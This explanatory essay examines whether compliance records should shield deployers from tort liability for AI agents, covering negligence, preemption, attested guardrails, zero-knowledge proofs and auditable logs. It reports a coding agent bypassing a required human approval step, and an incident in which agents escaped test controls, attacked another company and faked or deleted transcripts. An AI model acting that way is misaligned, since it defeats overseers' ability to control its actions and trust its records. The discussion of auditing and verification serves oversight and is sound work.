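# Should Proof of Authorized Procedure Shield Deployers from Liability for Harm Done by AI Agents?

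## The question and the tort rules behind it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. It can send messages, place orders or operate equipment. Companies that run agents can now keep a *compliance record*, which is signed and tamper-evident and is offered as proof that an agent followed its *authorized procedure*, the written rules under which it had permission to act. Sometimes an agent will follow its procedure and someone will still be hurt. How far the record should then protect the company from liability is a question of tort law, the rules on civil wrongs that cause harm. American courts have faced versions of this question since at least the 1890s, when the defendants were railroads that had taken every precaution the statute required.

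Suppose a property management firm uses an agent to run maintenance in an apartment building. One winter day, the agent shuts off the heating so that a contractor can repair the boiler. The firm's written policy permits every step the agent takes, and a signed record lists them all. A frail tenant gets dangerously cold and ends up in hospital. The policy did not include checking whether anyone vulnerable lived in the building, so the agent never checked. The tenant sues, and the firm produces the record.

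### What a claimant has to prove

The tenant's most likely claim is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a short guide for members of Congress, lists four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognizes, and the breach caused the injury. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

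Most of this is easy for the tenant to prove. A firm that controls a building's heat will struggle to deny that it owes the residents a duty of care, and a hospital stay is plainly an injury. To prove causation, the tenant has to show that asking would have made a difference, for instance because someone would have brought a space heater. The firm might argue that it could not have foreseen this particular chain of events, but that argument is weak. Courts generally require that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, as a working group of Singapore lawyers explains in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Illness from cold is a foreseeable result of turning off the heat in winter.

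That leaves breach. Would a reasonably careful manager have found out who could not do without heating before shutting it off?

A signed record can establish, in principle beyond dispute, that the agent did what was authorized. But it does little to show that what was authorized was reasonably safe, which depends on what the policy contained and on what the firm knew, or should have known, when it adopted the policy.

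The record may even help the tenant. According to IMDA, existing law can easily handle an agent that follows its instructions, because a court can "look through" the agent to whoever gave them. Cases in which an agent departs from its instructions are harder, because it is difficult to find any human intention behind the act. A firm that proves perfect compliance therefore gives up the excuse that the agent departed from its instructions. The record would help the firm more if the tenant instead alleged, for example, that the agent had left the heat off for longer than the policy allowed.

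Product liability, the other main route to compensation, is a form of *strict liability*, meaning liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant was a commercial seller of such products and sold this one, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss better than a consumer can. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, explains that courts examine the product itself in strict liability, rather than the defendant's conduct as they do in negligence.

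In practice the contrast is less sharp. The maker's care is irrelevant when a product has a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departs from its own design. For defects in design or warnings, most American courts use a risk–utility test, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) calls this test a form of reasonable care. A claim that an agent was defectively designed because it could cut off heating without human approval would therefore depend on much the same considerations as a negligence claim.

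The tenant cannot easily bring such a claim against the property manager, who used the agent but did not sell it. The company that sold it is a more natural target, if software counts as a product. In England it probably does not. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considers a purely software system unlikely to be "goods" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The taskforce gave this view in its July 2026 statement on AI harms, and Whittaker sat on the expert group behind that statement. American law is unsettled on whether software is a product.

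### How liability reaches the deployer

The property manager is a *deployer*, the person or company that puts an AI agent to work. The *developer* is the company that built the model. Real supply chains are longer. IMDA also lists tool providers, platform providers and "system providers", who assemble a model and tools into a working agent, and notes that one organization can fill several of these roles. Definitions of "deployer" also vary. IMDA reserves the term for enterprises and treats a private individual with a personal AI assistant as an end user. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers anyone who "uses, operates, integrates, or makes available" a frontier model, which includes such individuals.

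A deployer can most obviously be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to examine how a company selected its vendor, tested the agent before use, monitored its output and kept humans involved. The Singapore group would add the choice of task, since a deployer can be careless in giving an agent a job that no agent should have. Its members did not agree on how many safeguards are enough. They discussed an incident in which a coding agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval step, though the rule itself was sound. In the property manager's case, by contrast, any fault lay in the setup, which gave the agent control of the heating under a policy with a gap in it.

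A deployer may also be liable for what its agent tells people or does to them. Employers have long been liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*. The doctrine does not fully fit AI agents, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. Whittaker reports the UK taskforce's conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such. An employer can still be liable when an employee misuses one, and an organization with a duty it cannot delegate, such as a hospital trust's duty to patients, cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer's tool.

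This leaves a smaller gap than it may seem. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In the United States, Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to borrow from agency law, under which a company is responsible for acts it authorized or that outsiders reasonably believed it had authorized. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

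In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case in the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website correctly said that they could not, and Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

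*Moffatt* carries little weight as precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal that decided on written submissions, but it is a useful contrast with the heating case. Air Canada's chatbot departed from a correct written policy, whereas the property manager's agent followed a deficient one. The airline also tried to rely on terms in its tariff but never produced them, so the tribunal rejected the contract defense for lack of proof. A good compliance record would fix that kind of failure, but it would not have made the chatbot's answer true.

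### The compliance defense and preemption

If a legislature or government agency set the procedure, American law has two ways of giving weight to the defendant's compliance, and people often confuse them.

The *regulatory compliance defense* is a rule of tort law or statute that fully or partly protects a defendant who met a safety standard. In its common-law form, the claim goes ahead and the court decides how much weight to give the compliance. Under the majority rule, as Geistfeld describes it, compliance is only some evidence of reasonable care.

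Geistfeld explains why complying with a safety regulation may not be a complete defense. B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident that the precaution would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Reasonable care requires the precaution when B < PL. Suppose an activity carries two foreseeable risks, PL₁ and PL₂, and the regulator considers only the first. It finds that the burden of some precaution is less than PL₁ and makes that precaution mandatory. A court can accept this finding and still hold that the defendant should have taken a further precaution, because the burden of the further one is less than PL₁ + PL₂. The regulator's standard is then only a minimum. For compliance to be a complete defense, the regulator must have weighed the full set of risks and rejected the precaution the plaintiff is asking for, and the technology, costs and knowledge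 of risk must not have changed materially since. The defendant has to prove all this, because courts presume that safety standards are minimums.

Some critics think courts accept the defense too rarely. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars that restates and proposes law, argued that regulators have expertise and consider a whole field rather than the single accident before a jury. Geistfeld replies that agencies like the Food and Drug Administration oversee too many products to settle every safety question about each, so the presumption is usually right. That is an empirical claim, and Geistfeld accepts that the presumption should be reversed wherever regulation is comprehensive.

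The heating policy resembles the two-risk case because it covered the repair but not the danger to a frail resident. The firm is also in a worse position than a regulated defendant. Courts defer to safety standards set by legislatures and agencies because they respect those bodies and their advantages in making policy. Neither reason applies to a policy the firm wrote for itself.

Under *preemption*, which rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law displaces state law, including tort claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides it into express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation contains preemptive language, and implied preemption, where courts infer it from the law's structure and purpose. Implied preemption applies when federal regulation occupies an entire field or when state law conflicts with federal law, either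 because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs a federal goal.

A compliance defense and preemption can both end a lawsuit. A court considering the defense uses its own discretion to judge whether the defendant was careful enough, but preemption removes that discretion because the Constitution obliges the court to follow federal law. The court may then never reach the question of care, and Geistfeld observes that defendants understandably prefer preemption for this reason. Congress can prevent preemption with a "compliance savings" clause, which a one-page guide from Duke University (2022) describes as providing that complying with a federal statute does not relieve anyone of liability under state law. Preemption also requires a federal law, so a private firm's policy cannot preempt state law, however well the firm proves that its agent followed the policy.

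### Four possible effects and five questions

A compliance record could affect a claim in four ways:

- It could be a complete bar, so that the claim ends once the deployer proves that the agent kept to the procedure.
- It could shift the burden of proof or the loss. The usual device is a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion the court must draw from a proven fact unless the other side disproves it. Geistfeld cites a Colorado statute that presumes a product is not defective if it complied with a federal or state safety rule.
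- It could be evidence, which the jury weighs with everything else it hears.
- It could have no effect, because it does not bear on anything in dispute. Proof of careful procedure is no answer to a manufacturing defect, for example.

The tenant already has to prove negligence, so a presumption that the firm took care may change little once the tenant has evidence of what a careful manager would have done. The presumption would matter more if the statute required unusually strong proof to rebut it, or if the tenant could not obtain the facts.

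Which of the four effects is appropriate depends on how the procedure came about. The same five questions can be put to a drug label, a bank transfer or an AI agent:

1. Who approved the procedure?
2. Did they examine the risk that came about?
3. Was the defendant free to do more than the procedure required?
4. What did compliance do to the claim?
5. Which exceptions applied?

The first two questions help determine whether anyone made a judgment about safety that deserves a court's deference. The third matters because a company that couldn't legally add a precaution is in a very different position from one that could have but didn't. All three are easy to answer in the heating case. The firm approved its own procedure, nobody examined the risk to a frail tenant, and nothing prevented the firm from having its agent ask the residents before turning off the heat.

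## A signed proof that a safety filter ran

The heating example assumed that the firm's record was accurate. A tenant's lawyer would have little reason to assume this, since the firm writes the record and runs the computer that stores it. A signature shows that someone with the signing key produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but a firm that holds the key can sign a false record. Engineers can reduce the need to trust the deployer by putting the signing key in hardware that the deployer does not control, or by having the agent supply a mathematical proof that its action satisfied a rule.

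Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, take the hardware route for one common precaution. Many companies put a *guardrail* around an agent, meaning a filter that checks messages and actions and blocks those that look unsafe or break a rule. Someone who talks to the agent over the internet can't see whether the filter is on. The company may have misconfigured it, or may advertise a filter that it never runs. It will also be reluctant to open its system to auditors, because its prompts are trade secrets. Proof-of-Guardrail lets the company prove that the filter ran while keeping the agent behind it private. (Jin and colleagues call this company the developer, but for liability purposes it is the deployer.)

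### How the proof works

The system runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that shields a program and its data from the machine's other software, including the operating system. Jin and colleagues used an enclave, the version that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out. The system also uses hashes, which are short strings computed from a file or message that serve as its fingerprint. Changing one character of the input changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

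The proof takes four steps:

1. The deployer places the filter inside a wrapper, a program with public source code that handles everything going into and out of the agent. When the enclave starts, it hashes the wrapper. The result is called a measurement, and AWS describes an enclave's measurements as unique to that enclave.
2. The deployer then loads its private agent. A user's message *x* goes in, the agent works behind the filter, and a response *r* comes out.
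3. The wrapper computes Hash(*x*, *r*) and requests an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program ran, with which input and output. It contains the measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*). The platform signs it with a key that the deployer never holds.
4. Anyone with the attestation can check it offline. The signature must trace back to AWS, the measurement must match the hash of the public wrapper, and the message and response must hash to the signed value.

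If all three checks pass, the public wrapper produced that response to that message. The person checking no longer has to trust the deployer, but does have to trust AWS to measure the program correctly and protect the key.

Jin and colleagues tested the checks by altering a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification caught every change. These trials show that the parts work together correctly, but none attacked the hardware. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) reports that researchers with physical access to a machine have broken the protections of three major chipmakers. That should worry a court more when a deployer owns its servers than when it rents them, because the party with a motive to forge the record then has physical access to the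 machine.

Jin and colleagues found that the proof slows an agent down, with an average overhead of 34% and individual measurements between 25% and 38%. In one test, a response that took about 2.1 seconds on an ordinary machine took about 2.8 in the enclave. Each attestation adds roughly 100 milliseconds, and checking one takes about 5 milliseconds. The enclave also needs a larger machine that costs 18.5 times as much per hour, mainly because it has to hold a whole operating system and all the filter's software in memory. But the machine used for comparison is very cheap, and the larger one costs $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month.

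### What the filter missed

The main filter in these experiments was Llama Guard 3-8B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Jin and colleagues ran it on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Of the messages it flagged as unsafe, 59% were unsafe (a precision of 0.59), and it flagged 54% of all the unsafe messages (a recall of 0.54).

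Suppose 100 unsafe messages reach this filter. At a recall of 0.54, it flags 54 and lets 46 through. All 46 can carry a valid proof because the filter did run on them, and nothing in the proof distinguishes them from harmless messages. Given the filter's precision, it would also flag about 38 harmless messages, for a total of about 92 flags. In the test, about 13% of the messages it classified as safe were unsafe. That share would fall in ordinary traffic with fewer unsafe messages, but the filter would still miss 46 of every 100 unsafe messages if its recall stayed the same.

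Other tests of the same filter give different results. Jin and colleagues' figures give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56 for unsafe content. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison of fifteen filters, reports an F1 of only 0.30 for Llama Guard 3-8B on ToxicChat. A filter's accuracy evidently depends a lot on the tester's setup and choice of examples. *RealGuard* (2026), which tests filters on harmful responses across several datasets, again reports a recall of about 54% for Llama Guard 3-8B. Its F1 in those tests is 0.65, while several newer filters score about 0.81.

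Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", since they did not set out to build a better filter. They point out that the filter can make ordinary errors, and that a dishonest deployer can study the public filter and look for ways around it. A financial news agent could then mislead its users and still present a valid proof. The agent might also interfere with the filter if the wrapper lets it run commands inside the enclave, since the measurement does not cover the agent. Their remedy is to load the agent only as text prompts that cannot execute anything.

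In the experiment, the attestation also covered only the wrapper and not Llama Guard itself, because the wrapper ran inside the enclave but called the model through an outside service. Jin and colleagues say that the wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but they leave it to the user to decide whether to trust that service. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) make the general point in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of this kind of hardware, that protecting one component does not protect the memory, tools and other services around it.

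The other gap is in the demonstration that Jin and colleagues built on the messaging app Telegram. The attestation includes a hash of the response but omits the user's message, so an attested "No" would pass the checks no matter which question it was paired with. In a dispute over advice, the question could matter as much as the answer.

The proof is most useful against the allegation that prompted its design, that the deployer advertised a filter and did not run it. It is much weaker against a claim that the filter was inadequate, and could even help the plaintiff, because it identifies exactly which program the deployer chose and anyone can look up how often that filter fails. A deployer would struggle to call a missed message unforeseeable when published tests show the filter missing almost half of the messages it should catch. A better filter would not necessarily have been a heavy burden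 either. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, one of the newer models in *RealGuard*, scores about 81 with half as many parameters as Llama Guard 3-8B.

Jin and colleagues suggest that users should insist on proofs for "best-practice" filters, which the research community would identify through shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. That would give the choice of filter some outside support, but from people who had judged filters in general and had not considered the particular deployer's business or the people it might hurt.

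### Proving that an action met a rule

An attestation identifies the program that ran. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that some data satisfy a rule while revealing nothing else about the data. An honest prover can convince the checker when the data satisfy the rule, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so when they don't. A deployer could use such proofs to show that its agent stayed within a limit without handing over customers' private information.

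*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives an example from stockbroking. One agent prepares a client's order, and another must confirm that it does not exceed the client's $10 million cap. Today the first agent would either send the amount, which reveals more than necessary, or state that the order is within the limit, which is unreliable if someone has manipulated the agent. Gopalakrishna's system instead proves that a $7.35 million order is under the cap without revealing the amount.

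The proof starts with a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The prover publishes C = *v*G + *b*H, where *v* is the amount, *b* is a random number, and G and H are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. The random number hides *v*. The prover also cannot switch to a different amount later without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The checker knows the cap, and can compute

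cap·G − C = (cap − *v*)G − *b*H,

which is a commitment to the unused room under the cap, in this case $2.65 million. The prover then shows that both *v* and cap − *v* lie between zero and 2³² cents, or about $43 million. For an order of $12.5 million, cap − *v* would be negative, so no valid proof exists.

On one ordinary processor core, Gopalakrishna measured only 6.2 milliseconds to produce a 608-byte proof and 1.0 millisecond to check it. The system rejected 2,000 forgery attempts, as well as a valid proof that someone tried to reuse for a different order. The company's governance team signs each rule, so agents cannot loosen the cap themselves, but the deployer still wrote the rule.

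*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes extending the idea to any policy expressible in formal logic. An agent would have to attach a certificate to each proposed action, and the receiving system would refuse the action if the certificate failed. To make a policy provable, Gabbay turns it into an arithmetic expression that equals zero when the policy holds and is positive when it does not. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)². "And" becomes addition, since a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, since a product is zero if any factor is.

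The property manager might require, for instance, that the apartment in a shutoff order (*a*) match the one on the repair ticket (*t*), and that the contractor (*c*) be number 7 or number 9. The expression is

(*a* − *t*)² + (*c* − 7)²(*c* − 9)².

It equals 0 when the apartments match and the contractor is 9. If the contractor is 8 instead, it equals 1 and the agent could not obtain a certificate. Gabbay's paper provides the mathematics and a plan for applying it to agents, but not a working system. Gabbay also states that a certificate cannot show that the policy was wise or that the software translated it correctly.

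Some rules do not reduce cleanly to arithmetic because they call for judgment. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. Whether a property manager took reasonable care is a similar question. Proving that a large model computed its answer correctly is also too slow to do while an agent waits. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Attestation is therefore much more practical for a filter that is itself a language model.

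Even a sound proof of a well-written rule covers only the request the agent made. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) built a prototype that takes about 350 milliseconds to prove that an agent's plan satisfies a policy. They stress that a valid proof does not establish that the agent then carried out that plan. Circumstances can also change between the check and the action. The property manager's agent might prove that a two-hour shutoff is permissible in mild weather, then turn off the heat after the temperature has dropped. To connect the proof to what happened next, the firm would need evidence from the time of the action, such as an attestation or a trustworthy receipt.

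### The source-integrity gap

A zero-knowledge proof covers the value the prover committed to, but it does not show that this value came from the company's real records. If an agent commits to $7.35 million when the order book contains $12.5 million, the proof will be valid even though the order breaks the cap. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limitation than the resources needed to produce proofs. Four of the five comparable systems the paper reviews do not address it. The fifth, *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), relies on a trusted recorder and assumes that the recorder misses nothing.

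Gopalakrishna's preferred remedy is to produce the proof right beside the database and have the database sign the commitment. A more ambitious version runs the proving program in an enclave. The attestation then includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof incorporates a hash of the attestation, so nobody can pair a genuine attestation with someone else's proof. So far Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a software stand-in for the hardware. Anyone can derive the stand-in's root key, so the test shows that the steps work together but not that they are secure. Real hardware alone would not guarantee that the data is genuine, because an enclave of the AWS type has no network connection of its own and receives its data through the host machine. Whoever controls the host can feed the enclave false data unless it sets up its own encrypted connection to the database.

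Even then, the database may be wrong. Suppose the property manager keeps a register of frail residents and forbids its agent to turn off the heat in any building where one lives. The agent could prove that nobody in the building is on the register without revealing anyone's health to the contractor. But if the tenant moved in last month and the manager never updated the register, the proof is valid and the tenant still ends up in hospital. The lawsuit would then depend on how carefully the manager kept the register, which no proof about its contents can show.

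The proofs differ in what they could establish for a court:

- Proof-of-Guardrail shows that a known public program, with the filter built in, produced a particular response. It leaves open whether the filter was good enough and whether the outside services it called worked properly.
- A zero-knowledge predicate proof shows that a committed value satisfies a precise rule. It leaves open where the value came from and what the agent did afterward.
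- A certificate of validity would show that a proposed action satisfies a policy written in formal logic. It leaves open whether the policy was sensible and whether the translation was correct.
- An attestation tied to a zero-knowledge proof would also show which program supplied the value. It leaves open whether the underlying records were true.

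## Checking a claim that a person approved every email

Each of these proofs covers a single response or action. A deployer defending itself in court will often want to prove something broader, such as that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through that claim using an invented firm and invented records.

The firm's agent reads and summarizes a folder of documents and emails documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". On March 6, 2026, the agent logs a confirmation in its chat window, then emails an attachment to a press address. The mail gateway, which handles all outgoing mail, records the delivery. But the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions for such actions, has no record of a permission covering this email. Did a person approve it?

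### Rewriting the claim

Nobody can test the firm's statement as it stands, because it leaves open what counts as approval, which months it covers and which records would prove it. Zhao calls a claim *auditable* only if it settles four matters before anyone reads the evidence. The idea comes from professional auditing. Before accountants agree to vouch for a statement, they check that they have suitable criteria to judge it by and can obtain the evidence, and a claim like "our agent is safe" fails this check.

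Zhao rewrites the email claim as follows:

- The policy is version 3 of a rule called P-7. Every email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a *grant*, a permission from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.
- The scope is every such email that the agent sent from March 1 to March 31, 2026.
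- The records come from three writers. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.
- The decision rule has three outcomes. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one email in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

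Settling all this in advance stops the firm from choosing whichever definition of approval fits its logs. But the new claim is narrower than the old one. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, which can also leak secrets, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A firm could narrow a claim until it was sure to pass, so a court should compare the claim the auditor tested with what the firm told its customers.

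### Five states of the evidence

Zhao then varies the evidence that the auditor has.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, but it also allows the agent to email any address, although the task involves a single outside lawyer. The auditor can't confirm or refute the claim about March, because the configuration shows what the agent could do but doesn't record what it did. The unlimited permission might still be useful evidence for a plaintiff alleging careless setup.

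In State B, all three logs agree about an email. The authorization server recorded that user Alvarez approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded the delivery, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email complied with P-7, but verifying the claim about March requires the same match for every other email.

State C is the email to the press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account but names no grant. The authorization server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant that covers the email. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. Alvarez may well have wanted to send it, but a click in the agent's own window does not satisfy P-7. Zhao cites a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Under the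 draft, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A court might give the click more weight than the auditor does, because it is some evidence that a person agreed, even though the firm broke its own rule.

In State D, the agent's log entry for an email again names no grant, and it lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The authorization server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost log might have contained one, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

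In State E, the agent's log is signed and passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

An auditor can report that a claim is "undecidable", but a court has to rule for one side, so the burden of proof decides the outcome. A plaintiff suing for negligence normally carries that burden, so a gap in the logs may help the company that lost the records. If the deployer relies on compliance as a defense, it has to prove that it complied, and the gap counts against it. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the necessary information, but leaves the question open. A legislature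 that gives compliance records legal effect will have to answer it.

### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

The log in State E has *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered its entries since the agent wrote them. But it may lack *completeness*, because some relevant actions may never have been logged.

Many tamper-evident logs protect integrity with a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

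h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂, h₁), h₃ = H(e₃, h₂).

If someone edits the first entry, h₁ changes, and h₂ and h₃ no longer match. A firm that holds the signing key could still delete an entry, recompute the chain and sign it again. To prevent this, an outside party can keep a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint.

Suppose an agent sends emails *a*, *b* and *c* in one month, has grants only for *a* and *b*, and never logs *c*. In another month, it sends only *a* and *b*, with grants for both, and logs them. The two logs can be identical, including their hashes, signatures and outside checkpoint, yet the firm's claim is false in the first month and true in the second. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict for both months, so a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them. Zhao's formal proof is hardly more complicated than this. Stronger cryptography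 would not help, because it protects only what the agent logged.

A small experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, fits the argument. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The chain misses fabrications for much the same reason it misses omissions, since an entry that is false when written gets a valid hash like any other.

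Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that storing the hashes on a blockchain proves only that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. A compromised system could still suppress a real message and store the hash of a harmless substitute.

Agents themselves may tamper with the records. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and a few limited demonstrations in which agents faked a tool call.

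This casts doubt on one of Zhao's assumptions, that an agent may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it did not take. The argument about omitted emails still holds, because an agent that can also fabricate entries is even harder to vouch for. The verdict in State C is less secure, because several people or programs may share the account that the gateway recorded, so the finding that the agent sent the press email depends partly on the agent's own log.

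### Three conditions for agents

Zhao derives three conditions from the case. All of them are familiar to auditors, but agents make them harder to meet.

One is coverage, meaning that the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation, usually through a record that the agent does not write. A company's accounts can be checked against records that already exist, such as its bank's statements, but an agent's log has no such counterpart unless someone builds one. The mail gateway provides one in the example, and the boiler's controller might in the heating case. The auditor should compare the two logs in both directions, since a delivery missing from the agent's log points to an omission, and an entry in the agent's log with no matching delivery may be false.

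Authorization must also cover each action's details. Approval to "send an email" does not show that anyone agreed to a particular recipient and file, so P-7 requires the grant to name both. The approval must come from a record outside the agent's control, much as companies separate the employee who approves a payment from the one who makes it. Current standards don't fully provide for this. Zhao notes that the IETF draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the action requested but not details such as the recipient.

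Finally, the auditor must check whether the log is missing any records, as well as whether existing records have been altered. Zhao advises buyers who are offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write. Legal logging duties may not ensure that the necessary records exist, since the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

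The firm's claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One unapproved email and a complete log of grants are enough to contradict it, but supporting it requires evidence that would have exposed any unapproved email. Even meeting all three conditions may not be enough, because the gateway's log is also incomplete if the agent can open a web browser and use an outside mail service.

### Cryptographic and deployment assumptions

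Rhodes and Kang's *Proof of Execution* offers a way to measure the gap. Before an agent acts, a gateway checks whether a "contract" permits the action. The contract states who the agent is acting for, what it may do and for how long. A separate component carries out permitted actions, and a trusted recorder seals each step into a log. The system issues a certificate only if the log passes a fixed set of checks.

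An execution could pass every check and still have broken the rules. Rhodes and Kang prove that the probability of an attacker achieving this is at most

negl(λ) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The term negl(λ) covers cryptographic failures, such as a forged signature or two different inputs with the same hash. Here λ stands for the strength of the cryptography, and with modern signatures and hashes the term is close to zero. The other terms cover failures of deployment:

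- ε₁ is the probability that an action takes effect without entering the log, which Rhodes and Kang call a *trace-completeness failure*.
- ε₂ is the probability that a step depended on some input that nobody declared or captured.
- ε₃ is the probability that the recorder's clock ran out of order.

Longer keys do not reduce these three. If the firm can only be confident that unrecorded actions occur in fewer than one run in a thousand, the guarantee can be no better than one in a thousand, however strong the signatures are. The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder.

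Rhodes and Kang's remedy is to give only one component the credentials needed to change anything, and to require it to get a sealed receipt from the recorder before it acts. No action can then go unrecorded unless the credentials leak or another account has the same powers. A forgotten service account that can send email would defeat the scheme. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore has much more reason to ask who had the credentials than to attack the mathematics.

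Rhodes and Kang tested the prototype by altering, reordering or deleting log entries, and by having actions skip the gateway. They ran 10,000 trials of each test, and the prototype rejected every attack. All of these attacks left a detectable trace in the log, so the tests have little bearing on actions that never reach it. Rhodes and Kang accept that the results confirm that the mechanism works, but not that it is secure. The system added only about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution, so a deployer would find it hard to argue that keeping better records was too burdensome.

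Rhodes and Kang also acknowledge that if a contract authorizes harmful actions, harmful executions will have valid proofs, as they would under the policy in the heating case.

### What complete records leave open

Even if the firm has every record and each email matches a grant, the records cannot show what Alvarez understood. They show that someone using Alvarez's account approved a recipient and a file, but Alvarez may not have opened the file or recognized the address. People who constantly receive approval requests may start to trust the system and approve them without checking, a tendency known as *automation bias*. Zhao therefore recommends asking people to approve a defined batch instead of each email, but someone who approves twenty documents at once may read none of them.

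The records do not establish who is legally responsible either. If the attachment contained a client's secrets, the client's claim would depend on what the firm and its staff should have done to protect those secrets. Proof that Alvarez approved the email could even strengthen the claim by identifying an employee who may have been careless and whose carelessness the firm would have to answer for.

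For some policies, a log alone also can't show whether the agent complied. Zhao's example is a rule against disclosing identifying information. A log can show which file the agent sent, but someone still has to read the file to judge whether it identifies anyone.

### Getting the record into an American court

A deployer must authenticate its record before using it in federal court. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what the deployer says it is. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

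The deployer may not need a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person such as an engineer can certify a record generated by an electronic process, like the gateway's delivery log. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device, like the agent's hard drive, usually by showing that the copy's hash matches the original's.

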